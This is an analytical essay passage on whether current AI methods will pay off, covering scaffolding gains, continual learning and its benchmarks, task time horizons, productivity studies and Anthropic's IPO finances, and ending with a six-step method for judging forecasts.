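Suppose the new model in the invented table used 100 times as much training compute as the old one and nothing else changed. Plain scores rose by 40 points, or 20 for each tenfold increase in compute. Scaffolding added 20 points to the old model, the same gain as training it with 10 times the compute. It added 40 points to the new model, which would match a 100-fold increase if the same trend continued. The same software can therefore have very different compute-equivalent gains on different models.

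Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques for improving AI models, including tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several answers, and better training data. From published results, they estimated that most of these techniques improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. These estimates are now mainly of historical interest, because they came from much weaker models and each applied to a particular benchmark.

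Later experiments mostly report results in points, tokens or dollars. To convert Astra's 36-point gain into training compute, we would need to know how the Standard score rises when OpenAI increases only the amount of training, and OpenAI hasn't published that curve. If the curve levels off below a perfect score, no amount of extra training would let the plain model reach one, and the compute-equivalent gain would have no finite value.

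Opus 4.6, available by March, scored 42.4% on the public games with Fox and colleagues' record. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, scored 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. A better harness thus more than made up for at least four months of model development, although this comparison is rougher because the models came from different companies and only Opus 4.6 could write and run code.

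## Can models learn on the job?

Even a well-trained agent with good scaffolding has no information about a particular office on its first day. A new employee also starts without it but learns the local rules over the following months. This kind of continual learning is the clearest single test of the bet, because both sides have named it and made forecasts about it. In 2026 tests, agents with fixed weights improved over dozens of related tasks, sometimes as quickly as people. No one yet knows whether they could keep improving through months of real work.

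### Why new learning damages old skills

Because a released model's weights normally stay fixed, a manager's correction disappears at the end of the session unless the software saves it. Developers could keep training the model on each correction, but the same weights serve many skills, so learning a new skill can ruin an old one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, and there is some evidence that it is worse in larger language models.

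A model with only two weights can show the problem. Suppose it predicts delivery charges as

charge = w₁ + w₂e

where e is 1 for an express delivery and 0 for a standard one. The developer first trains it only on express deliveries, which cost $10. If both weights start at zero, training raises each of them to 5. The developer then trains it only on standard deliveries, which cost $2. Training lowers w₁ to 2 and leaves w₂ at 5, because w₂ has no effect on standard deliveries. The model now predicts $7 for an express delivery.

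Weights of 2 and 8 would give both charges correctly, so the model had room for both skills. It forgot the first because the second round of training included no express deliveries.

IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes three kinds of remedy. Replay mixes old examples with the new ones, which would lead this model to weights of 2 and 8. Another approach adds new capacity for each skill. The third, regularization, limits changes to weights that matter for old skills. Elastic weight consolidation, a method DeepMind introduced in 2017, does this by minimizing

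L(w) = L_new(w) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ,old)²

where L_new is the error on the new task, Fᵢ estimates how much weight i mattered for the old one, and λ sets how strongly to protect it. In the delivery example, this would hold w₁ somewhere between 2 and 5, so the model would get both charges somewhat wrong. Protecting an old skill can make a new one harder to learn.

Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital. But most experiments on continual learning have used models far smaller than commercial ones, and AI companies rely on substitutes for continual learning.

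### Five substitutes

Suppose a manager tells an agent on its first day that invoices from a builder called Mercer go to the Leeds office, except for repairs. The agent's developer has five main ways to preserve that rule:

| Method | What it stores | Where | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context window | The full record of the work | The chips' working memory | Anything that no longer fits |
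| Retrieval | Documents and past conversations | A searchable database | Anything the search misses |
| Notes | The agent's own summary | Text files | Details and evidence |
| LoRA | Changes in behavior | A small set of added weights | Exact facts and large new skills |
| Periodic retraining | Patterns from many jobs | The model's main weights | Rare details and recent events |

A long context window keeps the manager's exact words. But the model also stores a set of numbers for every token to avoid reprocessing the whole record for each new word. At 100 kilobytes per token (an invented but realistic figure), the 20 million tokens that might cover six months of work would need 2 terabytes. That is twice the size of a trillion-weight model stored at one byte per weight, and every agent with a different job would need its own record.

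Retrieval keeps the record outside the model, and software searches it for passages to put into the context window. Claude's memory of past chats works roughly this way. The search would probably find the Mercer rule when an invoice has Mercer's name on it, but might miss it when the invoice comes from a subsidiary with another name. The search can also return too much. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* says that Claude's memory leads it to bring up irrelevant facts, for example by linking a question about fruit flies to the user's job search.

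Notes take up less room because the agent decides what to keep. If it writes "Mercer goes to Leeds", it has lost the exception for repairs. It can also write down a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which players combine ingredients to make gems. After one combination failed, the memory software told the agent to avoid many others it had never tried, including one that would have worked.

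Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If W is a table of weights in the model, the adapted table is

W′ = W + BA

where B and A are two much thinner tables. If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million weights. With B 16 columns wide and A 16 rows high, the developer trains only 256,000 new ones, or 0.4% as many. Removing them restores the original model, but repeated training of the same addition can still overwrite what it learned earlier. Transformer compares LoRA to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can improve the recipes but would hardly turn it into a motorcycle repair manual.

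Periodic retraining uses records of past work to produce a new version of the model. Datawizz (2026), which sells software for this, describes a customer-support agent. When staff edit a suggested reply, the edit shows which wording they prefer, and when a customer reopens a case, the software counts it as a bad outcome. The company says known problems include noisy data, too much weight on recent requests, and the loss of existing abilities. A single instruction about Mercer would probably have little effect among thousands of examples, and the agent could repeat its mistake until the next version came out.

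### Weights that change during use

Google's Titans design, first published in December 2024, puts a small memory network beside a larger model whose weights stay frozen. The memory network changes its own weights as it processes text, and it changes them more when the text is surprising. In simplified form, each update is

M_new = (1 − α)M_old − η∇ℓ

where M is the memory network's weights, ℓ is its prediction error, ∇ℓ is the direction in which that error rises fastest, η sets the size of the step, and α is the share of old memory that fades. The first mention of the Mercer rule would cause a large change, and the tenth would cause very little. A high α makes room for new information by erasing old information, so the design controls forgetting without abolishing it. Developers would also have to save the memory network between sessions for the learning to last.

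Google's Nested Learning, from November 2025, extends the idea to several speeds. Some parts of the model change quickly to follow the immediate context, others change slowly to capture lasting patterns, and the deepest layers stay mostly fixed. According to IBM, a prototype called Hope predicted text better than a standard transformer and beat two rival designs at finding facts buried in long documents. Those tests don't measure whether a model gets better at a job. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, says the results suggest that learning at several speeds can reduce forgetting, though they don't solve it.

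*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026) describes an experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights could access those weights and its own graded answers, and could run itself to test changes. The model found a cause of its mistakes and edited the weights directly, without further training, which made it 6.6 percentage points more accurate on problems it had not seen. In one model family, only the largest model could do this, while the smaller ones made no edit or damaged themselves.

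An agent could use this method to make a correction permanent without using more compute per answer. But a job might require hundreds of edits, each leaving the earlier ones intact, and one successful edit is little evidence that hundreds would work.

### Does a substitute count?

Nathan Lambert, quoted in Transformer, called continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", a puzzle that researchers can't resist. He argued that larger systems would eventually learn in a way indistinguishable from human learning. Mowshowitz thinks models could transform the economy even if they never learned continually. Optimists like these judge an agent by how well it does the job, regardless of where it stores what it learned.

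Patel has three objections:

- The record keeps growing as an agent works for more people and for longer, which he thinks is not scalable.
- People compress what they learn, and compression helps them apply it to new cases. He likens a model's context to the memory of the rare people who can recall tables of random numbers years later.
- Laboratories use 30% to 50% of their computing power to serve customers, and the models learn nothing lasting from that work. He compares them to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to take an internship.

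The first objection is strong against context windows but weak against databases. At 20 million tokens every six months, a forty-year career would produce 1.6 billion tokens, or about 7 gigabytes of plain text, which would fit on a cheap memory stick. Finding the right passage and seeing why it matters is harder than storing the text.

The argument about compression is better. A clerk who has handled 500 invoices can often tell that the next one looks wrong without recalling any particular earlier one. A model with all 500 in its context might notice the same pattern, but would have to work it out again in each session or rely on a note.

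The brain may be closer to today's systems than Patel suggests when he says that people don't keep a separate, growing store of recent experience. According to Transformer, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and the neocortex changes more slowly. That would make a separate short-term store natural, but it also suggests that some experience should eventually move into slower, more permanent memory. An agent could do something similar by keeping notes during the day and training on them at night.

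His third objection is that a laboratory may be discarding valuable lessons even if notes are enough for each customer's agent to do its job.

### A test that could settle it

A good test would compare agents with new employees in an organization whose rules the model could not have seen in training:

1. Prepare about 1,000 related jobs, spread over six months, and change some of the organization's rules halfway through.
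2. Give an agent and several new employees the same jobs in the same order, with the same corrections. The employees should know the profession but not the organization.
3. Run a second copy of the agent and erase its memory before every job.
4. Return to early kinds of job without warning, to see how much everyone remembers.
5. Count the full cost, including computing, storage and the time people spend correcting mistakes.

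The jobs must be the same because the mix of jobs affects how fast anyone appears to learn. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) argues that the shape of a learning curve depends mainly on how often different situations come up, and less on the learner.

Comparing the agent with the copy without memory shows how much of the improvement comes from experience. Suppose the agent's error rate falls from 30% to 15%, but the copy has an error rate of 17% on the final jobs. Then most of the improvement came from easier jobs, and memory accounts for only two percentage points.

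If context can replace changes to the weights, the agent's error rate should keep falling about as fast as the employees', without a steep rise in cost. If it can't, the agent will probably learn the explicit rules in the first few days and then level off while the employees keep improving. Testers could also include an agent that updates its weights every night, to see whether that closes the gap.

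### What the tests of 2026 found

Each benchmark described below does only part of this. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without memory on six kinds of work. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a product database with obscure labels and quirks such as listing prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory searches per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change the format of some columns, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

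They measured learning as

gain = (score with memory − score without memory) / (maximum score − score without memory)

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. These are some of the results:

| Model | Form of memory | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history in context | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notes | 18.2% | $31.50 |
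| GPT-5.4 | Full history in context | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, a retrieval system | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notes | 7.8% | $14.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE, an updated playbook | 8.6% | $62.80 |

The agents learned from experience. Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. Their results support this for notes and ACE, but Mem0 did about as well as the full history on this measure. Agents often formed a wrong belief early and kept it after feedback contradicted it.

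The best gain, 25.4%, can't be used to compare agents with people, because no people took the test. Even an ideal learner would lose points while discovering the rules. The sequences had only tens of problems each, the models tested came out before Claude Opus 5, and the researchers tested no method that changes a model's weights.

*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) is closer to office work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 sequences of five assignments, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. In one sequence, a chip engineer's agent first reviews possible upgrades to a processor design, then diagnoses a fault, tests repairs, checks security and writes a notice for customers. Later assignments use findings from earlier ones.

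The best system, Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments when it could revise its work once after feedback, and finished all five in 23.3% of the sequences. The run cost $720.56, or about $2.50 per assignment passed. A submission must meet every requirement to pass, and the average assignment has about 27. If its errors were independent, an agent that met each requirement 98% of the time would pass only 58% of assignments.

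It is hard to tell how much the agents learned, because the researchers did not run copies with their memory erased between sequences, a comparison they recommend. The feedback results don't answer the question either, since an agent can do better on a second try without remembering anything afterward.

*ContinualSkillBench* (2026), another benchmark, runs five streams of 100 tasks both in sequence and independently, so researchers can measure the effect of experience. *The Agent's First Day* (2026) tests agents as workplace trainees, though each scenario has only two to six tasks.

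Li and colleagues compared agents with people, but in games instead of jobs. They wrote 20 text games with hidden and often perverse rules. In one, a player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, and hard work doesn't help. Agents and 21 to 30 college students played each game repeatedly, and the researchers counted the first five or ten attempts.

| Player | Best score | Average score | Rise from early to late attempts |
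|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Top five students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |
| Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 |
| Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |

The researchers emphasize that the best students outscored every agent, but they chose those students for their high scores, and the best student could differ from game to game. All three agents in the table beat the average best score of the top five students, so they must also have beaten the average for all students. Opus 5 in Claude Code also improved more between early and late attempts than the best students did.

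Memory seems to have caused much of that improvement. In a simpler harness that kept nothing between attempts, Opus 5's scores fell by 5.1 points from early to late attempts. When the same harness kept the full record, its scores rose by 11.4 points. Claude Code's gain was larger, at 27.1 points, because of differences in the harness, including how it manages memory and lets the model plan.

The better agents also applied rules to new situations. When the researchers changed the characters or layout but kept the hidden rules, Opus 5 in Claude Code improved by 3.77 points per attempt, compared with 4.30 when nothing changed. Claude Sonnet 5's improvement, in a different harness, fell from 4.90 points per attempt to 2.23. In a game about pleasing bosses, Opus 5 applied what it had learned from earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 started over with each new boss, testing its preferences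 from scratch.

Students were better at trying something different. After a bad attempt, the top three students set a new personal best on their next attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. An agent with this weakness could settle into an adequate routine at work and never find a better one.

These results are good evidence that models can learn unfamiliar rules without changing their weights. But a game with five or ten attempts and a clear score is much easier to learn from than a job where feedback is late, vague or missing.

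### The forecasts for 2026

Douglas predicted that in 2026 "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way", according to Transformer. In August 2025, Amodei, his boss at Anthropic, had said the company had some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed. Patel expected only a limited feature called continual learning in 2026, and thought human-level learning was another 5 to 10 years away.

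Microsoft released a partial version of on-the-job learning in November. *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models* (Dotson, 2026) reports that the company's Foundry platform lets experts rate and comment on records of an agent's work. Teams can use those ratings to improve the agent, test the changes, and make each improvement the new baseline. Customers can also use their own data to train supported models with reinforcement learning, so experience at a company can change a model's weights. But people still have to organize this process, whereas an employee can simply hear a correction and remember it the next day.

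With only weeks of 2026 left, Douglas's forecast looks wrong. He didn't define "satisfying", and the game results would support him if short-term learning from text were enough. But a solution to continual learning should also work over months in a real organization, and there is no good public evidence that any system can do that. The October tests of leading agents all used frozen weights. After July's Hugging Face incident, Pathways AI likewise described continual learning as something done through scaffolding and text files, and said nightly updates to the weights were only a hope.

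The labs could have methods they don't yet trust enough to release. If a model learned from every conversation, malicious users could teach it to behave badly. Goodhart also points out that customers expect a model that worked yesterday to work today. The lack of a product is therefore weaker evidence against Douglas than a failed six-month trial would be.

The first half of Patel's forecast was roughly right. Foundry's learning loops are the kind of limited progress he described in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, though Microsoft calls them something else. Datawizz, which sold a product called Continuous Learning in January, isn't one of the large laboratories he had in mind. His forecast was also much easier to meet than Douglas's, because a modest feature with the right label would have been enough.

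The second half puts human-level continual learning between about 2031 and 2036, so it is too early to judge. The game results make the later end of that range look a little less likely, since agents already learn some unfamiliar rules as fast as good human players. The later dates remain possible, because an agent could learn a game in ten attempts and still be no better at a job after six months than after the first week.

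## Do better models do more useful work, and does it pay for the investment?

An agent can be worth paying for even if it never learns a job as an employee does, but it must be reliable enough that checking its work takes less time than doing the work. Models have improved quickly by this standard, and Anthropic's revenue has grown more than tenfold in a year, but there is much less evidence that customers produce more by using the models.

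### Longer tasks and higher success rates

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how long a task an agent can finish. METR times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The curve has roughly this form:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, p(t) is the model's chance of success, H is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p(t) to 80% gives an 80% horizon of H/4^(1/β). If β is 1, a value chosen for illustration, the 80% horizon is H/4 and the 99% horizon is H/99.

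METR estimated the 50% horizon at about 3.6 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. With β at 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks that take about seven minutes. Because it would fail about half of the 12-hour tasks, a manager could not rely on it for jobs of that length.

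The highest time-horizon estimates are the least certain. METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) it called any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks near that length. Suppose it had 12 tasks of 16 hours each. A model with a 16-hour horizon would pass about six of them and one with a 32-hour horizon about eight, a difference that luck alone often produces.

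### Checking and trying again

An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time, and never repairs a mistake, finishes only 0.95^20, or about 36%, of its tasks. Now suppose it checks each step and retries once when it notices an error. If it notices a share d of its errors, and a retry works with probability r, its chance of getting a step right becomes 0.95 + 0.05dr. These are the chances of finishing all 20 steps:

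| Share of errors noticed | Retry works 95% of the time | Retry works 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 36% |
| 50% | 59% | 47% |
| 80% | 79% | 54% |
| All | 95% | 60% |

Noticing an error helps an agent a great deal when the error is a slip, such as a mistyped file name, because a second try will probably succeed. It helps much less when the agent has misunderstood the job, because it is likely to misunderstand it again.

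An agent can also repeat the whole task. If each attempt has a 36% chance of being right, three independent attempts have a 74% chance of including at least one right answer. A programmer can find it by running tests on three versions of a program, but a lawyer with three conflicting memos has to do the research herself to know which one is right.

How much time an agent saves at a given success rate depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose an employee needs ten hours to write a report and two hours to check one written by an agent, and she has to write it herself whenever the agent gets it wrong. At a 50% success rate, she spends seven hours on average and saves three. At 80%, she spends four and saves six. At 20%, she saves nothing. If checking took five hours, she would save nothing even at 50%.

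### More code and a few more releases

*AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) describes a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang that compared programmers' activity with the software they produced. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

One explanation is that most of the work on a release isn't coding. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast but doesn't speed up the rest, releases will rise by 30% when coding is about 36% of the work. The programmers could also have put more code into each release, or written code that nobody needed. The flat downloads are a reason to suspect that some of the extra software had little value. But new programs can take time to attract users, and a company's internal tools may have no public downloads.

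McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found a similar gap between activity and results. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%, which is disappointing after a year in which models improved so much. However, the survey could miss a large increase among companies that already benefited, because a company whose gain grew from 1% of profit to 10% would have answered yes both times.

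Customer spending looks much more favorable. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the 12 months to September, up from about 950 a year earlier. Net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as before. Companies rarely increase their spending that much on something they consider useless, but they can spend heavily while still finding out whether it works. $100,000 is probably less than a large American company pays for one experienced programmer.

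### Slow adoption or missing ability

The usual explanation for modest results is that companies need time to connect agents to old software, rewrite their procedures and decide who answers for mistakes. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel calls this explanation "cope" that avoids admitting the models lack the necessary abilities. He quotes AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks how, if integration is so slow, skilled and enterprising immigrants manage to join an economy immediately.

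Patel thinks a model as capable as a person would be even easier to hire. It could read a company's messages and files within minutes. Employers often can't tell a good applicant from a bad one, but a company that was happy with one copy of a model could start another. He argues that if models were that good, companies would already be spending trillions of dollars a year on them.

The comparison with immigrants leaves out how much of the economy is set up for people. An immigrant accountant joins a system of contracts, licenses and courts, and her employer knows what to do if she steals or makes a serious mistake. Unlike her mistakes, a flaw in a shared model might also turn up in a thousand offices on the same day. A company could reasonably restrict even a very capable agent until the agent had a long record of good work.

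Low revenue may also reflect a shortage of supply. Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic has consistently had more demand than its computing power could serve. This somewhat weakens the inference from low revenue to low ability. But if a model could do the whole job of a $100,000 employee, customers would bid its price up toward that amount, and Anthropic has instead been cutting prices.

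Anthropic is the best example for Patel's side. It has early access to its own models and no reluctance to use them, so slow adoption can't explain why it still needs so many people. Its staff grew by about 170% in the year to September, to around 5,300, which means it hired at least 3,300 people while selling models that it hopes will eventually do much of their work. The models may well have made its staff more productive, since revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million.

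Patel is right that slow adoption can't be the whole explanation, but his argument is about AI that could fully replace a worker. It doesn't show that companies already get all they could from agents that do half of a job well, and many probably don't.

### Anthropic's revenue and losses

Anthropic's October prospectus gave outsiders their first detailed look at a leading AI laboratory's accounts. The annual figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. The quarterly figures are from the amended prospectus of November 2, as reported in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second quarter.

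| Period | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | Loss of $2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | Loss of $8.06 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73 billion | Loss of $1.67 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | Profit of $0.97 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | Loss of $0.57 billion |

Anthropic took in more in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025. Growth then slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Lower prices and contract discounts took about $600 million off the increase. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to a period when customers disliked some of Anthropic's models and OpenAI did better, and he expects growth to pick up again. If he is right, customers change suppliers quickly, which is a worry for a company with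 long contracts.

Anthropic's third-quarter loss had two main causes. The company spent $5 billion on computing power at short notice, which costs much more than capacity ordered years ahead, and it recorded a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity. It paid none of that $2 billion in cash during the quarter, and without the charge it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

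The much larger net loss for the first half of the year, $80.7 billion, came mostly from a revaluation after investors came to think that Anthropic was worth more. The company had borrowed money through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If a company borrows $1 billion this way and its shares then triple in value, the lender's right to shares is worth about $3 billion, so the company records a loss of $2 billion, although it has paid out no money. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* puts the revaluation of these notes and similar instruments at $72.4 billion.

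Running existing models for customers is very profitable for Anthropic. Tom's Hardware estimates that it cost the company $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, leaving 85 cents of every dollar of revenue. Marketing and payments to resellers reduced that to 66 cents. Tom's Hardware also estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing power for training, research and its own use of Claude.

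Training works more like a running cost for Anthropic than a one-time investment, at least while rivals keep improving. Optimists can argue that the company would make a large profit if it stopped developing new models, but that profit probably wouldn't last, because customers would leave for better ones. Revenue per dollar of computing power has also fallen lately, from $2.08 in the second quarter to about $1.72 in the third.

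### From $475 billion to $895 billion

Press reports of what Anthropic has promised to spend on computing power differ by hundreds of billions of dollars because they count different things. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* gives two totals, one with leased chips and one without. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a third, and UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* explains what that total includes.

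| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Over $475 billion | Mint | Agreements for computing capacity over seven to ten years, without leased chips |
| At least $518 billion | Reuters, quoted by IBTimes UK | Expected spending over a decade, from an earlier confidential prospectus |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion in signed agreements, plus capacity reserved for 2028 to 2031 |
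| Over $750 billion | Mint | Computing capacity plus leased chips |
| $782 billion to $807 billion | Tom's Hardware | Every deal named in the first prospectus, adding minimums, maximums and estimates together |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases, from the amended prospectus |

The last figure is the best one for most purposes, because the company calculated it and it includes deals signed after September. It leaves out the capacity reserved for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic expects to cost another $125 billion to $150 billion. Adding that cost would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

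Some of these promises are much firmer than others. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts Anthropic's total minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft at $276.2 billion. Once the suppliers deliver the capacity, Anthropic owes the money even if it doesn't use the capacity, though it can drop any part of the Microsoft deal that arrives too late. Its deal with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, is less firm because from early 2027 either company can end it with 90 days' notice.

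Anthropic can afford the next year. It owes $69.8 billion in the 12 months from the end of September, when it had about $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit. Whether it can afford later years depends on growth. Tom's Hardware estimates that its five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. Computing took 58% of revenue in the third quarter. At that share, Anthropic would need about $178 billion of revenue a year to support those deals, or 2.6 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. If revenue keeps growing by 47% a quarter, it will reach that level in less than nine months. At 10% a quarter, it will take two and a half years.

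The payback for Anthropic's suppliers depends partly on the same growth. The three cloud companies' minimums come to roughly $34 billion a year if spread evenly over the contracts. Amazon's share equals about 19% of its cloud business's unfilled orders. Amazon and Google also own stakes in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion each, so money moves in both directions between them and Anthropic. Anthropic's orders are therefore weak evidence that data centers will pay off. That depends on whether businesses outside this group keep buying.

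### OpenAI and the share sale

OpenAI hasn't published comparable accounts. In September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, up from just over $40 billion in an August report. Such a large jump in about seven weeks calls for some caution. If the newer figure is right, OpenAI's revenue is almost the same as Anthropic's, which was $67.8 billion at a yearly rate in the third quarter. Mint reports that OpenAI's losses grew in the second quarter and that earlier this year it raised its planned spending on computing power to about $750 billion through 2030.

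Investors were nervous before Anthropic's share sale. According to Saini and Wang's *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, stock markets around the world had fallen sharply over the debt behind the AI boom, and some investors had cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. OpenAI filed confidentially for its own listing in June, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that it would not go public this year because of concerns about AI safety.

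Anthropic held its initial public offering on November 19. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78. The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any earlier initial public offering. The shares opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at over $2 trillion, and then slipped.

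A stock's first day of trading is weak evidence of how it will do in the long run. In Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026), Sam Grelck of Truist says he wouldn't view the share sale "as a verdict on AI". Truist studied 32 of the largest offerings ever and found that more than half of the stocks lost at least 50% at some point in their first year.

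### Two companies and $40 trillion of work

Mint reports that Anthropic's prospectus values the work that knowledge workers around the world did in 2025 at $40 trillion. A comparison with the two laboratories' revenue needs some assumptions:

- Anthropic's third quarter continues for a year, and the Axios figure for OpenAI is right. Together they then earn about $138 billion a year.
- All of that money pays for work. In fact, many people use OpenAI's products for other things.
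- Pay for knowledge work is close to its value. It is probably lower, since employers keep part of what their staff produce, and a company selling shares has reason to choose a large estimate.

On these assumptions, the two companies take in about 0.3% of the value of knowledge work, or one dollar in 290. If pay is only half of that value, they take in 0.7%.

In December 2025 Patel wrote that the laboratories' revenue was four orders of magnitude too low for models as capable as human knowledge workers. He overstated the gap, though it was still enormous. He says only that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars. If they earn $40 trillion a year, a gap of four orders of magnitude would mean revenue of $4 billion. Anthropic alone took in $4.59 billion in 2025, and OpenAI's annualized revenue was over $20 billion, according to Sherwood News. Their combined revenue of about $25 billion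 was too low by a factor of 1,600, or a little over three orders of magnitude. If knowledge workers earn $10 trillion, the factor was 400. At the third-quarter pace of revenue, the gap from $40 trillion is now about two and a half orders of magnitude.

Even an accurate comparison of revenue with pay doesn't measure how much work AI does. If agents did every knowledge worker's job at a tenth of the price, the laboratories would earn $4 trillion, only a tenth of the value of the work. Much of their current revenue also comes from tasks that nobody would have hired a person to do.

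Patel wrote in the same essay that models were becoming "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict". Revenue is now growing faster than one would expect from that remark. These two laboratories could reach $200 billion a year well before 2030, the date in his forecast. For now, though, he seems right to doubt that they will have automated all knowledge work by then.

### What revenue and share prices can show

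Anthropic could pay for its computing by selling assistants that fall far short of general intelligence. In its prospectus, Anthropic pitches "virtual collaborators" for more than a billion knowledge workers by 2028, according to Latent Space's *Anthropic files for $2T IPO in 2 weeks*. If employers paid $178 a year for each of a billion workers, Anthropic would have the revenue it needs for its five largest computing deals. At $40 trillion a year for a billion workers, the average worker produces $40,000 of value, so an assistant that made each worker 1% more productive would be worth $400 per worker a year. An assistant might provide that gain even if it forgot everything overnight and needed constant supervision.

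A crash in AI shares wouldn't show that present methods had failed. CBS reporting in Ya Libnan attributes the market's recent swings to debt, a possible political crackdown and Jensen Huang's departure from Nvidia, none of which affects what a model can learn. Successful methods could even hurt investors if competition between equally capable agents passed most of the benefit on to customers.

A crash could still delay the technology, because laboratories that can't raise money will train fewer models and run fewer experiments. That delay would make forecasts such as AGI by 2030 less likely to come true. The crash would be evidence about the methods themselves only if investors were selling because customers had tried agents on whole jobs, found that the agents couldn't do the work, and stopped paying.

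## How to judge whether the bet is paying off

New models, record scores and company results come out almost every week, and people on every side of the argument can find support for their view in them. A forecaster will learn more from them if she decides beforehand what would count as success and how much each possible result should change her mind.

### Six steps

Sholto Douglas's forecast that models would reliably handle company expense reports by the end of 2026 had a task and a deadline but no test. A forecaster could turn it into a testable claim like this:

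1. Choose one claim and a date. Strong evidence about revenue can be almost worthless as evidence about learning, and a claim without a date can never fail. Here the claim is that present methods will produce an agent that can process a mid-sized company's expense reports by December 31, 2027.
2. Define the capability by a test. Two people can agree that an agent must be "reliable" and mean different things. Here the agent gets 1,000 reports, and 50 of them contain something that a good accountant would question. It must refer those 50 to a person and process the rest.
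3. Fix the conditions. Otherwise a developer could pass by training on the same reports, spending $500 on each, or writing special rules for that company. Here the reports come from a company that has never shared them, and each may cost at most $2. The agent must be a product on general sale with its ordinary scaffolding, and it may make no more than ten mistakes.
4. Record what each view predicts, as a probability. Once the result is known, almost anyone can explain why it fits what they believed all along. An optimist might give the agent an 80% chance of passing, and a doubter 60%.
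5. Attribute the result. Testers can run the old and new models with the old and new scaffolding, in all four combinations. If last year's model also passes with the new scaffolding, the result is weak evidence of progress in models.
6. Update. The forecaster changes her belief by as much as the recorded probabilities require, however exciting or disappointing the result feels.

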